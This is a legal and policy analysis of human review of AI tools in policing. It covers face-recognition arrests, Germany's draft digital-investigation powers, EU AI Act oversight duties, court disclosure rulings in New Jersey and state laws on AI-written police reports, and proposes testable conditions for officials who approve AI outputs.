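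Joe Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, which he asked it to cancel. After some telephone calls, an official typed information into a template, and the system produced a letter offering to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. The letter called this a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then told him he still owed the interest, because the official had meant to settle only the tax and leave the interest for later.

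All three judges accepted that the letter naturally meant the payment would settle the debt. But two of them held that a decision to cancel the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. The official had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to bind the tax office. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare.

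Justice Kerr disagreed, arguing that an authority should not be able to disown what looks like its decision by pointing to a difference between the document and the official's thoughts. The official had the power to make the decision, had dealt with the request and had deliberately produced the letter. Kerr also thought that computers were quickly making the idea that decisions involve a human mental process out of date. Australian agencies already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, and some laws expressly allowed computer programs to make them.

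Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because the appeal was too unlikely to succeed (The Tax Institute, 2018). The academic article *Deliberation and automation* later argued for a flexible, modern interpretation of the word "decision".

The majority's test might help people like Dolan, because an approval given without thought would not count as a decision. But it could also hurt them, because a court that can review only "decisions" may have nothing to review. An agency can also disown a computer's mistake in a citizen's favour, as in Pintarich's case, which he lost because nobody had thought about the interest.

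The test is also easy to satisfy. If Price looked at the two photographs and thought "that's him", she went through a mental process and reached a conclusion. *Pintarich* concerns an official who never considered the question, whereas nominal review usually involves one who considered it with too little information.

Kerr's approach is better for the public, as long as courts can still set the decision aside. Price's approval would count as a decision because she had the power to arrest and appeared to use it. A court could then ask whether she used it lawfully, and the police force could not avoid the question by admitting she hadn't been thinking.

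### The constable's own suspicion

English arrest law depends more directly on what the official thought. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (House of Lords, 1996), a constable arrested a man after a superior officer named him at a briefing as involved in a murder. The man argued that the constable had no reasonable grounds of his own.

The judges applied a two-part test. The constable who makes the arrest must actually suspect the person, and the information in the constable's mind must give a reasonable person grounds for the same suspicion. That information can come from someone else and can turn out to be wrong. But a superior's order to make the arrest is not enough by itself, because Parliament gave the power to the constable, not the superior.

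O'Hara lost. The evidence about the briefing was thin, but the courts held that the briefing had given the constable enough grounds for suspicion. Under this ruling, constables must have their own suspicion, but they do not have to repeat an investigation that others have done.

In *Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire* (2001), the Court of Appeal accepted that an entry on the Police National Computer could justify an officer's suspicion. A face match differs in that the software only finds a resemblance, whereas a person normally enters a warning on that database for a reason. But a court could well decide that a strong match, confirmed by a trained operator and by the constable's own comparison, was enough for reasonable suspicion. The rule in police guidance that a match is only a lead is stricter than the law of arrest, so breaking it does not automatically make an arrest unlawful.

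Price must also believe, on reasonable grounds, that the arrest is necessary, for instance because Dolan might otherwise destroy evidence. Even a perfect match doesn't establish this. If the software ticked "prompt and effective investigation" on the form and she can't explain why a voluntary interview would not have worked, the force may lose on this point alone.

Dolan's strongest advantage is that the police bear most of the burden of proof. In a claim for false imprisonment, he only has to show that they detained him, which nobody disputes. The police then have to prove that Price suspected him, and that she had reasonable grounds for suspecting him and for thinking the arrest was necessary. They will normally have to call her as a witness, and his lawyer can ask her what she saw in those 40 seconds.

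Dolan could still receive very little in damages. In 2007 police in Essex planned to arrest the entertainer Michael Barrymore (legal name Michael Parker), but the officer who knew the case was stuck in traffic and a colleague made the arrest instead. The colleague didn't know enough to have reasonable grounds, so the arrest was unlawful. The Court of Appeal held in 2018 that Barrymore could recover only nominal damages because the police would have lawfully arrested him anyway. Dolan's force would likewise argue that any constable who had studied the match properly would have arrested him too. Dolan would answer that studying it properly would have included calling his employer.

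An unlawful arrest doesn't automatically keep evidence out of an English trial. Suppose the officers searched Dolan's flat after arresting him and found stolen phones that had nothing to do with the shop. A judge may exclude the phones under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act if using them as evidence would make the trial too unfair. But judges often admit reliable physical evidence despite police mistakes.

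### Why an American court might ignore the 40 seconds

In the United States, an arrest requires probable cause. Courts judge this mainly by the facts the police had, and the officer's private thoughts usually don't matter. An officer can also act on a request from colleagues who have probable cause, without knowing all their reasons. If Price worked in Ohio and arrested Dolan in the street, a court would ask whether the match and anything else the police knew amounted to probable cause, and would spend little time on whether Price had really considered the form.

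The Supreme Court's closest guidance may be *Florida v. Harris* (2013), which held that a trained drug-detection dog's alert can give police probable cause to search a vehicle if evidence shows that the dog is reliable. The defendant must have a chance to challenge that evidence, for example by questioning how the dog was trained and tested.

A similar approach to face matches would make the software's testing more important than the officer's reading time. It would also expose a weakness in many searches, since a system that returns a list of candidates for almost any photograph is like a dog that alerts at almost every car. A court can infer little from the system's having returned Dolan's face without evidence of how often the top candidates, or those an operator selects, are the right person.

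When a defendant asks the court to exclude evidence, the prosecution usually has to justify the arrest if the police made it without a warrant. If they had a warrant, the defendant generally has to show that it was invalid, for instance because the officer deliberately or recklessly misled the magistrate. An officer who leaves the face search out of the warrant request may therefore make the arrest harder to challenge, as well as making the search harder to detect.

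American courts exclude evidence from unlawful arrests more readily than English ones, but they make a large exception for mistakes. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), police in Alabama arrested a man because a neighbouring county's database wrongly showed a warrant for him. They found drugs and a gun. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence by five votes to four because the error was isolated negligence. Under the ruling, courts can still exclude evidence when police behave recklessly or repeatedly make the same kind of mistake. A defendant who wants to make that argument about a face match needs records of other wrong matches, which few departments keep.

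An innocent person such as Dolan has no trial at which to have evidence excluded. He could sue for damages, but officers have immunity unless they violated clearly established law, and a city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. Williams settled with Detroit, which never admitted in court that his arrest was unlawful.

### Two versions of the same 40 seconds

The result of Dolan's case may depend on what Price did between opening the form and approving it. She may have compared the faces, noticed the same scar on both chins and believed Dolan was the robber, or she may have pressed the button while talking to a colleague and arrested him because the system had put him on her list.

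| Legal route | She compared the faces and suspected him | She approved the form without looking |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection (UK) | Arguable, because she considered the match but had little information | Probably a breach, with compensation for any harm |
| Public law | Probably lawful if she was free to refuse | Unlawful surrender of her discretion, and perhaps a declaration saying so |
| English arrest law | Lawful if the match gave reasonable grounds and she reasonably believed the arrest was necessary | Unlawful unless she formed her own suspicion before the arrest, with damages that may be nominal |
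| American arrest law | Depends on how reliable the match was | The same |

The 40 seconds fit both versions, so the time alone can't settle the case. The short time still helps Dolan under English arrest law, because the police force has to prove the first version and Price must give a convincing account of it. In a judicial review, Dolan would have to prove the second version himself, probably without hearing Price questioned.

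For this reason, the old claim for false imprisonment is likely to help Dolan more than the newer law on automated decisions. But it helps only people the police detain. If a prosecutor had spent 40 seconds approving a charge against him and he had not been detained, he could not have used it. English courts review decisions to prosecute only in exceptional cases, and usually expect defendants to raise their objections at trial.

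## Writing conditions for AI use that can be tested

A court can examine the 40 seconds Hannah Price took to approve the form only after the arrest, and must then work out what she was thinking. A rule written in advance could set out what she must do before approving it. Governments often promise that police will use AI only under "clearly defined conditions", but it is hard to write conditions that others can check.

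A condition is testable if two outsiders who read the same file would usually agree on whether the official met it. Suppose the policy at Price's force requires officers to "consider each match carefully". The force and Dolan's lawyer will disagree about whether Price did, and nothing in the file can settle it. If the policy instead requires her to record one piece of evidence that doesn't come from the photograph, the lawyer can check the file for it.

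### Germany's bill on digital investigations

Germany is trying to write conditions for two kinds of police software. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would add two sections to the Code of Criminal Procedure. Section 98d would let investigators use software to compare a face or voice from a criminal case with publicly available pictures and recordings on the internet. At present they may only do this by hand, with an ordinary search engine. Section 98e would let them search across the police's own databases with analysis platforms like those Palantir sells.

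Under section 98d, investigators may search to establish the facts of a case, or to identify or find a suspect or witness. They need specific facts pointing to an offence "of considerable importance" in the individual case. The bill's main examples are the offences for which German police may tap phones. Other ways of getting the information must also be hopeless or much harder. Investigators may not use live pictures, and they must delete whatever gives them no lead. A prosecutor orders the search. In an emergency, police investigators can order it themselves but need the prosecutor's decision within 48 hours.

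Section 98e is stricter about the offence, which must be on the phone-tapping list and serious in the individual case. But it doesn't require investigators to try easier means first, and names nobody who has to approve the search. Investigators must give reasons for each use, start it manually and take their search terms from the facts of the case. The platform can draw on police reports and case files, which include data about witnesses and people who reported crimes. It can also use data from phone taps and seized devices where necessary, but not data that police obtained in other cases by bugging homes or secretly searching computers.

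Suppose the robbery took place in Kassel instead of Reading, and the man took €400. Robbery is on the phone-tapping list, but a prosecutor would still have to decide whether this one was of considerable importance, and two reasonable prosecutors could easily disagree.

The "no easier means" condition is useful because it should make investigators check the roadside cameras and ask the neighbours before they search for a face. Anything they learn that way doesn't depend on the search. But section 98d requires them to log only the name of the software, the time, details that identify the data they collected, and the unit that ran the search. Because they don't have to log what else they tried, an outsider couldn't tell from the log whether the search was necessary.

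The German government put forward its draft of the law in April 2026, although some trade publications report that Germany adopted the law that month. The government sent the draft to the Bundesrat, which represents the states, on 1 May. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, first debated it on 8 July and referred it to the legal affairs committee, according to the Bundestag's *Entwürfe zur Stärkung der digitalen Befugnisse von Ermittlungsbehörden* (2026). In September the interior committee heard experts on three government bills about digital investigative powers, and their views ranged from approval to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). On 20 October the parliament's news service still described powers of automated data analysis as "planned" in *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026).

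### What the Constitutional Court required

Section 98e responds to a ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on 16 February 2023. Hesse and Hamburg had passed laws allowing their police to analyse pooled data to prevent crime, and the court found both laws unconstitutional. It struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own. Although the ruling concerned crime prevention, the federal government accepts that most of it also applies to prosecutions.

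The court held that analysing data can intrude on people's privacy further than collecting it does. How serious the intrusion is depends on the kind and amount of data and on the method. Checking one number plate against one database is fairly mild. The intrusion is more serious if software runs open-ended searches for patterns that no officer has asked about, or if it evaluates the facts itself instead of showing where records match. If a law sets few limits on the data or methods, the police may analyse data under it only if they meet the constitutional requirements for deeply intrusive surveillance, such as phone tapping.

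This lets lawmakers choose between limiting what the software can do and making it harder for police to use. The approach is sensible because it depends on how the software works, so a supplier can't escape it by calling the product "decision support".

The court was also concerned about what this report calls creeping automation, that analysis software might change police work so much that people would have only a minor role, and that the software might even replace their decisions.

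### A human at the beginning and the end

The government believes that section 98e deals with this concern. The software may only prepare and provide data, so that investigators can make their own assessments and decisions. An investigator must start every search. The section also forbids automated decisions based solely on the analysis if they directly harm someone's legal position or seriously affect them. The government concludes that a human is involved at the beginning and end of the process.

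But the same section also lets the software leave out information that is irrelevant to the search and give some search criteria more weight than others. Suppose the platform in Kassel produces Dolan's name because his car was near two earlier robberies. The investigator can check both sightings, but not a record the software left out, such as one showing that he had lent the car to his brother.

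Germany's Federal Bar (BRAK), which represents about 166,000 lawyers, makes a similar point about face searches. An investigator or judge may notice if the software picks out the wrong person, but normally nobody will look again if it misses a photograph of the suspect in another town at the time of the crime. BRAK's *Stellungnahme Nr. 21* (2026) argues that in such cases the software's selection effectively replaces the human decision, for example when a judge issues a search warrant. BRAK concedes that people who search by hand also miss things, and that the suspect can produce the photograph later. But he has to know that it exists, and by then the police may have searched his home.

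Some of the best conditions appear only in the government's explanatory notes. Under the notes, investigators should compare the facial features themselves and make sure a picture is not AI-generated before they follow up a hit. They must also put the hits and their web addresses in the case file, where the defence can eventually see them. For section 98e, the results must show which police records they are based on and why. An outsider could check whether most of these conditions were met. But the sections themselves don't state them explicitly, and German courts treat such notes as an aid to interpretation, not as law.

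The notes also rule out scoring people by risk and using software to invent leads or hypothetical crimes. WisteV (2026), an association of lawyers who specialise in economic crime, wanted the law to ban both explicitly. The government thinks these bans already follow from the limits on what the software may do. A defence lawyer would still be better off with an explicit ban than with an argument about what it means to "prepare" data.

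The duty to give reasons for each search is also weak if the investigator can choose them from a menu, because the file will then contain reasons even if she had none. The notes suggest an on-screen form where she enters or selects the possible offences and the facts behind the suspicion. Price's form, which arrived already filled in, had the same problem.

### What the lawyers objected to

BRAK and WisteV commented on the justice ministry's draft of 12 March, before the government finalised the bill. Both want a judge to approve the searches. WisteV notes that police need a judge's order to tap a phone, and it considers a face search more intrusive because it may cover millions of internet users who have nothing to do with the case. The bill uses the list of offences that applies to phone tapping but does not require a judge's order. For section 98e, WisteV wants the judge's order to name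 the databases that investigators may search.

The German government cites EU law to justify letting prosecutors order face searches. It also argues that the comparison takes only seconds and that nobody at the police sees the data of people who don't match. BRAK, the German federal bar, agrees that a prosecutor's order satisfies EU law but thinks the intrusion calls for a stronger safeguard. The government's argument doesn't support section 98e, which requires nobody's approval.

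A signed and dated order would make it easy to test whether a judge had approved a search, but how much protection the order gave would depend on what the judge saw. The magistrate who signed the warrant for Robert Williams in Detroit had not received the video. A useful rule would therefore also list what the application must contain, such as the image, its quality and the inquiries police have already made.

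The lawyers also object to the threshold in section 98d. The section lists the phone-tapping offences only as examples, so WisteV fears that prosecutors could order a face search for almost any offence of medium seriousness. Both organisations want a closed list, which would be much easier to check but might not stay narrow. BRAK cites a warning from the federal data protection commissioner that lawmakers keep adding offences to the phone-tapping list.

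BRAK also wants stricter conditions for searching for a witness than for a suspect, as German law already has for phone taps and house searches. It criticises the lack of a training requirement for face searches, since investigators need to know the error rates and how to verify a hit. A training requirement is easy to test by checking whether the force has a record that the investigator took the course.

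The bill's conditions may be impossible for any software to meet. The government's notes forbid a permanent database of faces from the internet. WisteV cites a technical report, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which found that software can't compare a face with internet pictures without building a reference database. The Bundestag's research service largely agreed. Investigators could build a temporary database for each case, but BRAK doubts that this is practical. The EU's AI Act also bans using AI to build face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. The government interprets this ban as allowing the police to collect the pictures without AI, but WisteV expects that the courts will have to decide. If the critics are right, investigators will have to break the rule or give up the tool, and there will be pressure to relax the rule.

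The government's formal reply, printed with the bill, responds only to the Bundesrat, which wanted to widen section 98e to include a power to pool data purely for a prosecution. The Bundesrat also questioned why prosecutors' own data should be excluded. The government replied that police already keep their data permanently ready for searching, but it promised to consider the proposal. The July bill does settle a smaller question BRAK raised about chance discoveries. Investigators may keep a hit that gives them a lead in another criminal case, subject to the Code's usual limits on reusing data.

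Tom Jennissen, a critic of Germany's recent police laws, reports that justice minister Stefanie Hubig has described the new powers as clearly limited "tools". Some of the limits are clear. An auditor with a good log could tell whether investigators had searched a live stream or included data from a bugged home, but nobody could tell from a log whether an investigator had made her "own assessment".

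### The EU's AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. These include many police and court tools, such as software that identifies people by their faces at a distance, estimates the risk of reoffending or helps judges research facts and law. The duties for these tools were due to apply from August 2026, the date given in the German government's notes, but the EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027. The ban in Article 5(1)(d) on predicting crime solely from profiling already applies.

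Under Article 6(3), a tool on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. This exemption may cover software that performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. It cannot cover software that profiles people, so a bail score stays high-risk even if every judge ignores it. But a company that sells summaries of case files to courts could argue that its tool only does preparatory work.

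The supplier makes this assessment itself before it puts the tool on the market, when no judge has used the tool and nobody can measure its influence. Researchers needed long trials in Dane County and Utah to find out how much one simple score influenced decisions. A better rule would make the exemption temporary and require the supplier to compare decisions made with and without the tool.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk tools so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or stop them. Article 26 requires the police force or court to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Awareness of bias is harder to check than training records. Neither article limits how many outputs one person may review, so Price could have had a training certificate and full authority to refuse, and still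 have had 30 forms to clear.

For face identification, the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police where they consider this requirement disproportionate. The German bill contains no such exemption, so the requirement would presumably apply in Germany from December 2027 unless another law exempts the police.

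A requirement that two people check a match separately depends on what "separately" means. Two people approved the match in the Williams case, but the supervisor already knew which photograph the analyst had chosen. To make the check testable, a police force could give the second examiner the whole list of candidates without the first examiner's choice, and record both choices before either examiner sees the other's. Even then, their agreement would not corroborate the match, because both would have judged the same blurred picture.

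Article 26 also has special rules for face searches in recorded footage. Police must limit each search to what is strictly necessary for a specific offence, document it in the police file and report on their searches every year. They may not base a decision that harms someone legally on the result alone. A targeted search for a suspect needs approval from a judicial or administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. But police don't need this approval to identify a possible suspect for the first time from objective facts linked to the crime. The search for the man in the Reading shop began this way, and this use is probably very common. Section 98d is stricter than the Act here, because a prosecutor has to order these searches too.

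### Who and where in South Wales

Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal for England and Wales held that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over who went on the watchlist and where the cameras went. One category on the list covered people about whom the police wanted intelligence, which could mean almost anyone who interested them.

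The ruling suggests testing a condition by asking whom or what it excludes. If a police force can't describe a person who would not qualify for its watchlist, the condition does nothing. The German threshold of "considerable importance" would pass this test because it plainly excludes a stolen bicycle, but the government could make it clearer by giving examples of borderline cases.

The court also found that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force pointed out that an officer checked every match. The judges thought this a valuable safeguard but not a substitute for testing the software, because people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

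### Detroit's rule on line-ups

The 2024 settlement between Robert Williams and Detroit addresses the step where his case went wrong. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face match, or a face match followed by a line-up. They also can't put someone in a line-up because of a face match unless independent and reliable evidence links that person to the crime.

Detroit's rule is much more precise than the AI Act's rule against relying "solely" on a match. A detective could claim to satisfy the Act's rule by showing the match to a witness, or perhaps by looking at the two photographs himself. Detroit's rule explicitly excludes the most tempting kind of false corroboration. A lawyer can check compliance by looking for the independent evidence in the file and comparing its date with that of the line-up.

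People can still argue about what "links" a person to a crime. One way to narrow the argument is to ask how many innocent people the same evidence would fit. Well over 100,000 people live in Reading, so living there adds almost nothing to a face match. Only a few dozen may have driven past the shop within ten minutes of the robbery, so that evidence adds more.

### Eight things a condition can fix

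The conditions in these rules fall into eight groups, according to what they specify. The table gives a fairly good existing example of each and shows what the example leaves open.

| What the condition fixes | Existing example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and offence | Section 98e requires an offence on the phone-tapping list | When an offence is serious "in the individual case" |
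| Authorization | A prosecutor orders a search under section 98d | What the prosecutor must see first |
| Data | Section 98d excludes live pictures | Whether the image is good enough to search with |
| Permitted weight of the output | In Detroit, a match followed by a line-up can't justify an arrest | How far a match may count alongside other evidence |
| Corroboration | Detroit requires independent evidence before a line-up | How strong the link to the crime must be |
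| Order of work | The AI Act requires two people to verify a face match separately | Whether anyone forms a view before seeing the output |
| Reasons for agreeing | *Loomis* requires judges to explain which other factors support the sentence | Whether the judge wrote the reasons before or after seeing the score |
| Records | Section 98d requires a log of the software, the time and the unit | What the investigator did with the result |

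Lawmakers have paid most attention to purpose, authorization and data, which determine whether police may run the software at all. The rules cover the order of work and the reasons for agreeing in much less detail, though these affect what an official does with the output. Nominal review happens at this later stage, when an officer who has complied with every German threshold can still accept the result without thinking.

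### Rewriting the rule

The condition "a human takes the final decision" could become eight clauses that an outsider can check. The version below is for face matches in recorded footage and includes a rough guess at the time each clause would take.

| What it fixes | Clause | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and offence | The officer names an offence on a published list and the inquiries already made. | 4 minutes per search |
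| Authorization | A trained supervisor outside the case approves the search beforehand, or within 48 hours in an emergency. No examiner handles more than 20 matches a shift. | 5 minutes per search |
| Data | The examiner records the image, database and similarity threshold, and rejects any image below a published standard of quality. | 2 minutes per search |
| Order of work | The examiner lists the features visible in the image before opening the results. If the examiner picks a candidate, a second examiner chooses from the same results without seeing that choice. | 4 minutes per search and 5 per match |
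| Permitted weight | A match may start an inquiry. It may not justify an arrest, search or charge, even if a witness then picks the same person from a line-up. | None by itself |
| Corroboration | Before an arrest, the officer records evidence that links the suspect to the crime and doesn't depend on what he looks like. The officer also checks where he was at the time, or records why this wasn't possible. | 60 minutes per match |
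| Reasons for agreeing | The arresting officer writes, without AI, why the evidence is sufficient and what counts against it. | 5 minutes per match |
| Records | The force keeps the full list of candidates, both examiners' choices and the time of each step, and gives them to the prosecutor and the defence. | 5 minutes per match |

Price could not have arrested Dolan under these clauses, because the photographs were her only evidence. A check on his whereabouts could have led her to his employer in Slough. The clause on data might have ended the other investigation before it reached Williams, since the analyst recorded the image quality as "poor".

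An officer can still cheat by writing "car seen near shop" on every form, but an auditor can check that claim against the roadside cameras. Nobody could disprove a claim that she had considered the match carefully.

The clauses set no minimum reading time because officers could meet one by leaving the form open without reading it. A cap on the number of matches is harder to get around and addresses the real problem, which is workload. The cap of 20 is arbitrary, and each force should set its own after timing how long a proper comparison takes.

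### What the clauses would cost

On these guesses, each search takes 15 minutes of extra work and each match another 75 minutes. If half of all searches produce a match, as in Detroit, 1,000 searches would take 875 extra hours. Police forces in England and Wales make about 300,000 searches a year, so they would need 262,500 extra hours, or about 160 full-time staff working 1,600 hours a year each. If finding corroboration takes four hours on average instead of one, they would need about 450 staff.

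Much of this work isn't new, because British officers are already supposed to make further inquiries before they act on a match. A force that says it has no time for corroboration is probably not following its existing guidance. Without the hour for corroboration, the clauses would take the time of about 70 staff. These figures depend on guesses, but they suggest that a national police service has enough staff to review face matches carefully.

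The German estimates leave out this kind of cost. Most states couldn't estimate their extra spending, according to the Bundesregierung. One state expected to need two to four staff posts to run and develop both kinds of software, and its estimate doesn't mention time for checking the results.

The time these clauses take may not be their biggest drawback, because they would also prevent police from arresting people whose matches are correct but impossible to corroborate. Police could still watch these people or ask them to attend a voluntary interview. The rule would need an emergency exception for suspects who seem likely to hurt someone soon, and the officer would have to record the danger. A police force should publish how often officers use the exception, so that others can see whether it has become routine, as it would be if it covered half of all arrests.

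### Changing the clauses for other tools

The eight groups also work for other software, though the clauses have to change. Before opening a risk score, for example, a judge can record whether she would grant bail, which takes perhaps a minute. After seeing the score, she records her final decision and a sentence of reasons. The court then has a record of how often she changes her decision after seeing the score, which an agreement rate can't provide. However, judges may become attached to their first answer and ignore a score that should have changed it.

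The officer would dictate an account before reading the AI-written draft of a police report. This might lose the department little time, since the trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, found no significant time saving from AI drafting.

Live alerts leave no time for corroboration before an officer approaches someone, so the clause on permitted weight matters more. It could allow an alert to justify a conversation but not an arrest. Whether alerts are worth checking depends on how many are useful. In a German project in Mannheim and Hamburg, software watches for movements such as punches and kicks. Of more than 1,400 alerts, police considered only 11 relevant, according to Jennissen. If each alert takes two minutes to check, staff spend more than four hours checking for every relevant incident. A condition on the tool's purpose could require police to switch it off if its share of relevant alerts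 falls below a set level.

Software that searches through evidence is the hardest case, because an official can't explain why she agreed to leave out evidence she never saw. If software picks out the important moments in four hours of video, a prosecutor could watch a random 5% of the rest, which takes about 12 minutes. But if a minute that clears the defendant is in the rest, she has only about a 5% chance of seeing it. Samples from hundreds of cases would show how often the software misses things, but they would do little for any one defendant. He needs a separate clause that gives his lawyer the whole recording and the means to search it.

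## Enforcing the conditions

The eight clauses would protect Mark Dolan only if Constable Hannah Price followed them. If she arrested him on the face match alone, someone would have to notice the breach. The police released him after nine hours, so no defence lawyer studied the file for a trial and no judge saw it. The chance of finding such a breach depends on who may look at the records and whether the force kept any.

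### What the defence can find out

In November 2019 a gunman took $8,950 from a shop in West New York, New Jersey. Detectives sent a still from a camera to state analysts, who found no match but offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the footage to the New York City police, who searched their databases and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees then picked out his photograph. One had not seen the robbery but believed she had seen the robber visit the shop earlier.

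In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2023), Arteaga's lawyer asked for 13 items about the search, including the software's name, error rates and source code, any edited versions of the still, and the analyst's training. Prosecutors handed over two, the matched photograph and a list of candidates with their scores. The trial judge refused the rest, partly because the New York police held them. She also reasoned that the witnesses, not the software, had given the police probable cause. But as the Robert Williams case showed, a line-up built around a face match adds little evidence beyond the match.

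In June 2023 the appeal court ordered prosecutors to provide everything Arteaga had asked for. The prosecutors said they couldn't, largely because police in another state had made the match, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024). By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children.

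The ruling helped at least one other man, who told Arteaga in a courthouse cell, "Because of your case, I'm going home!" But Tamar Lerer of the state public defender's office said in 2024 that prosecutors were telling defence lawyers to subpoena the information themselves.

New Jersey's Supreme Court returned to the subject in June 2026, in a murder case from Jersey City. An informant had recognised a man in street footage by his nickname and given police his Instagram name. An officer ran the profile picture through a face search, which led to Tybear Miles. Prosecutors gave Miles's lawyer four pages of results. One of the two searches ranked him eighth out of ten. The court's opinion describes the other inconsistently, first as putting five pictures of Miles at the top and later as matching five other people. The state police said they had no record of a request in the case.

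Fasciale (2026), in *State v. Tybear Miles*, wrote for a unanimous court that defendants don't automatically get all 13 items. Prosecutors in Miles's case must identify the tools they used and explain how they used them, and the court expects this to be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. This minimum includes the software's version, published error rates, the original and edited pictures, and the photographs that matched. A defendant can get source code and other trade secrets only by showing a particular need for them. Knapp (2026), in *New Jersey Supreme Court orders disclosure of police facial recognition use*, points out that the duty to disclose applies even if prosecutors don't plan to use the match at trial.

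This is a sensible compromise. The list of candidates shows Miles's lawyer that seven pictures scored higher than his client's in one search, and he can ask whether police investigated the people in them. The lawyer himself told the court he didn't know how helpful the source code would be. But the court let the trial judge decide what should happen if prosecutors can't produce the records, so Arteaga's problem could recur.

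### The police case against disclosure

New Jersey prosecutors argued that the face search was irrelevant because the informant's tip would have led officers to the same witnesses anyway. That may be true, but the defence can't test it without knowing when officers ran the search and what they did next.

NJSACOP (2025), the association of the state's police chiefs, objected to disclosing the source code of a tool that had played "only a minimal role". Some suppliers also make police sign non-disclosure agreements to protect their products from competitors. Trade secrecy is a reasonable argument for withholding code, or for letting only an expert see it, but not for withholding a list of candidates, which would be of little use to a competitor.

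The state's attorney general sided with the police on the burden of disclosing the software's "inner workings" but conceded that basic facts about a search were "much less burdensome to produce". These facts are easiest to produce if the system saves them when the search is run. The court ruled five years after the search for Miles.

Police have their best argument against the conditions when a case is urgent. In December 2025, someone stole a car on Long Island with a three-year-old in the back seat. One plate reader recorded the car eight minutes later and another recorded it after about 40 minutes, which helped police find the child, according to WKBW's *NY lawmakers weigh new restrictions on license plate reader cameras*. Officers shouldn't have to write a long explanation before searching in a case like this. Urgency justifies quick access and sometimes delayed disclosure, but it doesn't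 justify keeping no record, because software can log a search without delaying anyone.

### The drafts that Draft One didn't keep

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not keep its drafts of police reports after an officer had copied the text into the final report and closed the window. An Axon manager had said publicly that Axon did this deliberately, to spare customers extra trouble with disclosure.

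Suppose a police report includes the sentence "The suspect reached for his waistband," but the video doesn't show it. Without the software's draft, nobody can tell whether the officer added the sentence from memory or missed something the software made up, so the officer can blame the software.

Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for police chiefs in Massachusetts, told a 2026 conference that agencies should be ready to prove how they created a report. According to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, he said, "The software does not testify." If an agency discards the AI's draft, it has only the officer's word for which parts the officer wrote.

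According to The Spokesman-Review, California and Utah have passed laws on AI-written police reports. Utah's SB 180 requires each police agency to have a policy on generative AI. A report written with the help of generative AI must include a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have read the report and checked its accuracy. This certification is a second signature in addition to the one on the report, and an officer can sign both without reading the report.

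California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires a police report written with AI to name every AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage went into the report. The draft doesn't count as the officer's statement. The law also limits what suppliers may do with the agency's data.

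On 30 November 2026, members of the New York State Assembly held a hearing on police use of AI. Defence lawyers warned that undisclosed use could threaten civil rights (Wooten, 2026, *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence*). A prosecutor and the attorney general's office also took part. The most relevant bill is A9253-A, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the executive law* (2025).

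| | Utah | California | New York bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice on the report | Yes | Yes, naming each program | Yes, marking the AI's text where feasible |
| Officer's confirmation | Has reviewed it for accuracy | Has reviewed it and the facts are true | Has reviewed it for accuracy |
| First draft kept | Not required | As long as the report | As long as the report |
| Record of use | Not required | User and footage | User, all source material and later changes |
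| Face matches and other leads | Not covered | Not covered | Police must name the tool and its role |

The New York bill would require police to disclose any AI that helped an investigation, even if it only produced a lead. When police arrest or cite someone, both that person and the prosecutor would have to receive the police report. Police would have 20 days to disclose any later use. The Policing Project's *Police Disclosure of AI*, a similar model law, explains that prosecutors can tell the defence about AI only if police tell them first. Under such a law, Dolan would learn about the face match even though nobody charged him.

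Enforcement is the weak part of the bill. Only the attorney general could sue over a missing disclosure or a deleted draft. Residents could sue over a missing public list of AI tools or a missing policy, but only after giving the agency 90 days' notice. The bill doesn't require courts to exclude evidence. It hadn't passed by June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY A09253* (2025). LegiList's *S 10425* (2026) shows a matching Senate bill in committee in May. If neither passes before the two-year session ends in December, supporters will have to introduce the bill again.

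### Throwing out the evidence

Arteaga's lawyer also tried to have the witnesses' identifications excluded. The detective had fumbled the instructions for the line-up. When the injured employee chose a photograph, he asked her "One Hundred Percent?" instead of letting her say in her own words how sure she was. The trial judge agreed that police hadn't followed all the rules, but she decided that cross-examination and a warning to the jury could address this. Arteaga pleaded guilty, so there was no jury trial and neither safeguard was used.

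A second New York bill, Open States' *A 7172* (2025), would restrict the use of AI outputs in court. It would also require independent audits, and a committee approved it in May 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A07172* (2025). The restriction might have had little effect in Miles's case, because the prosecutors never planned to show the jury the face match. They relied on people who recognised him.

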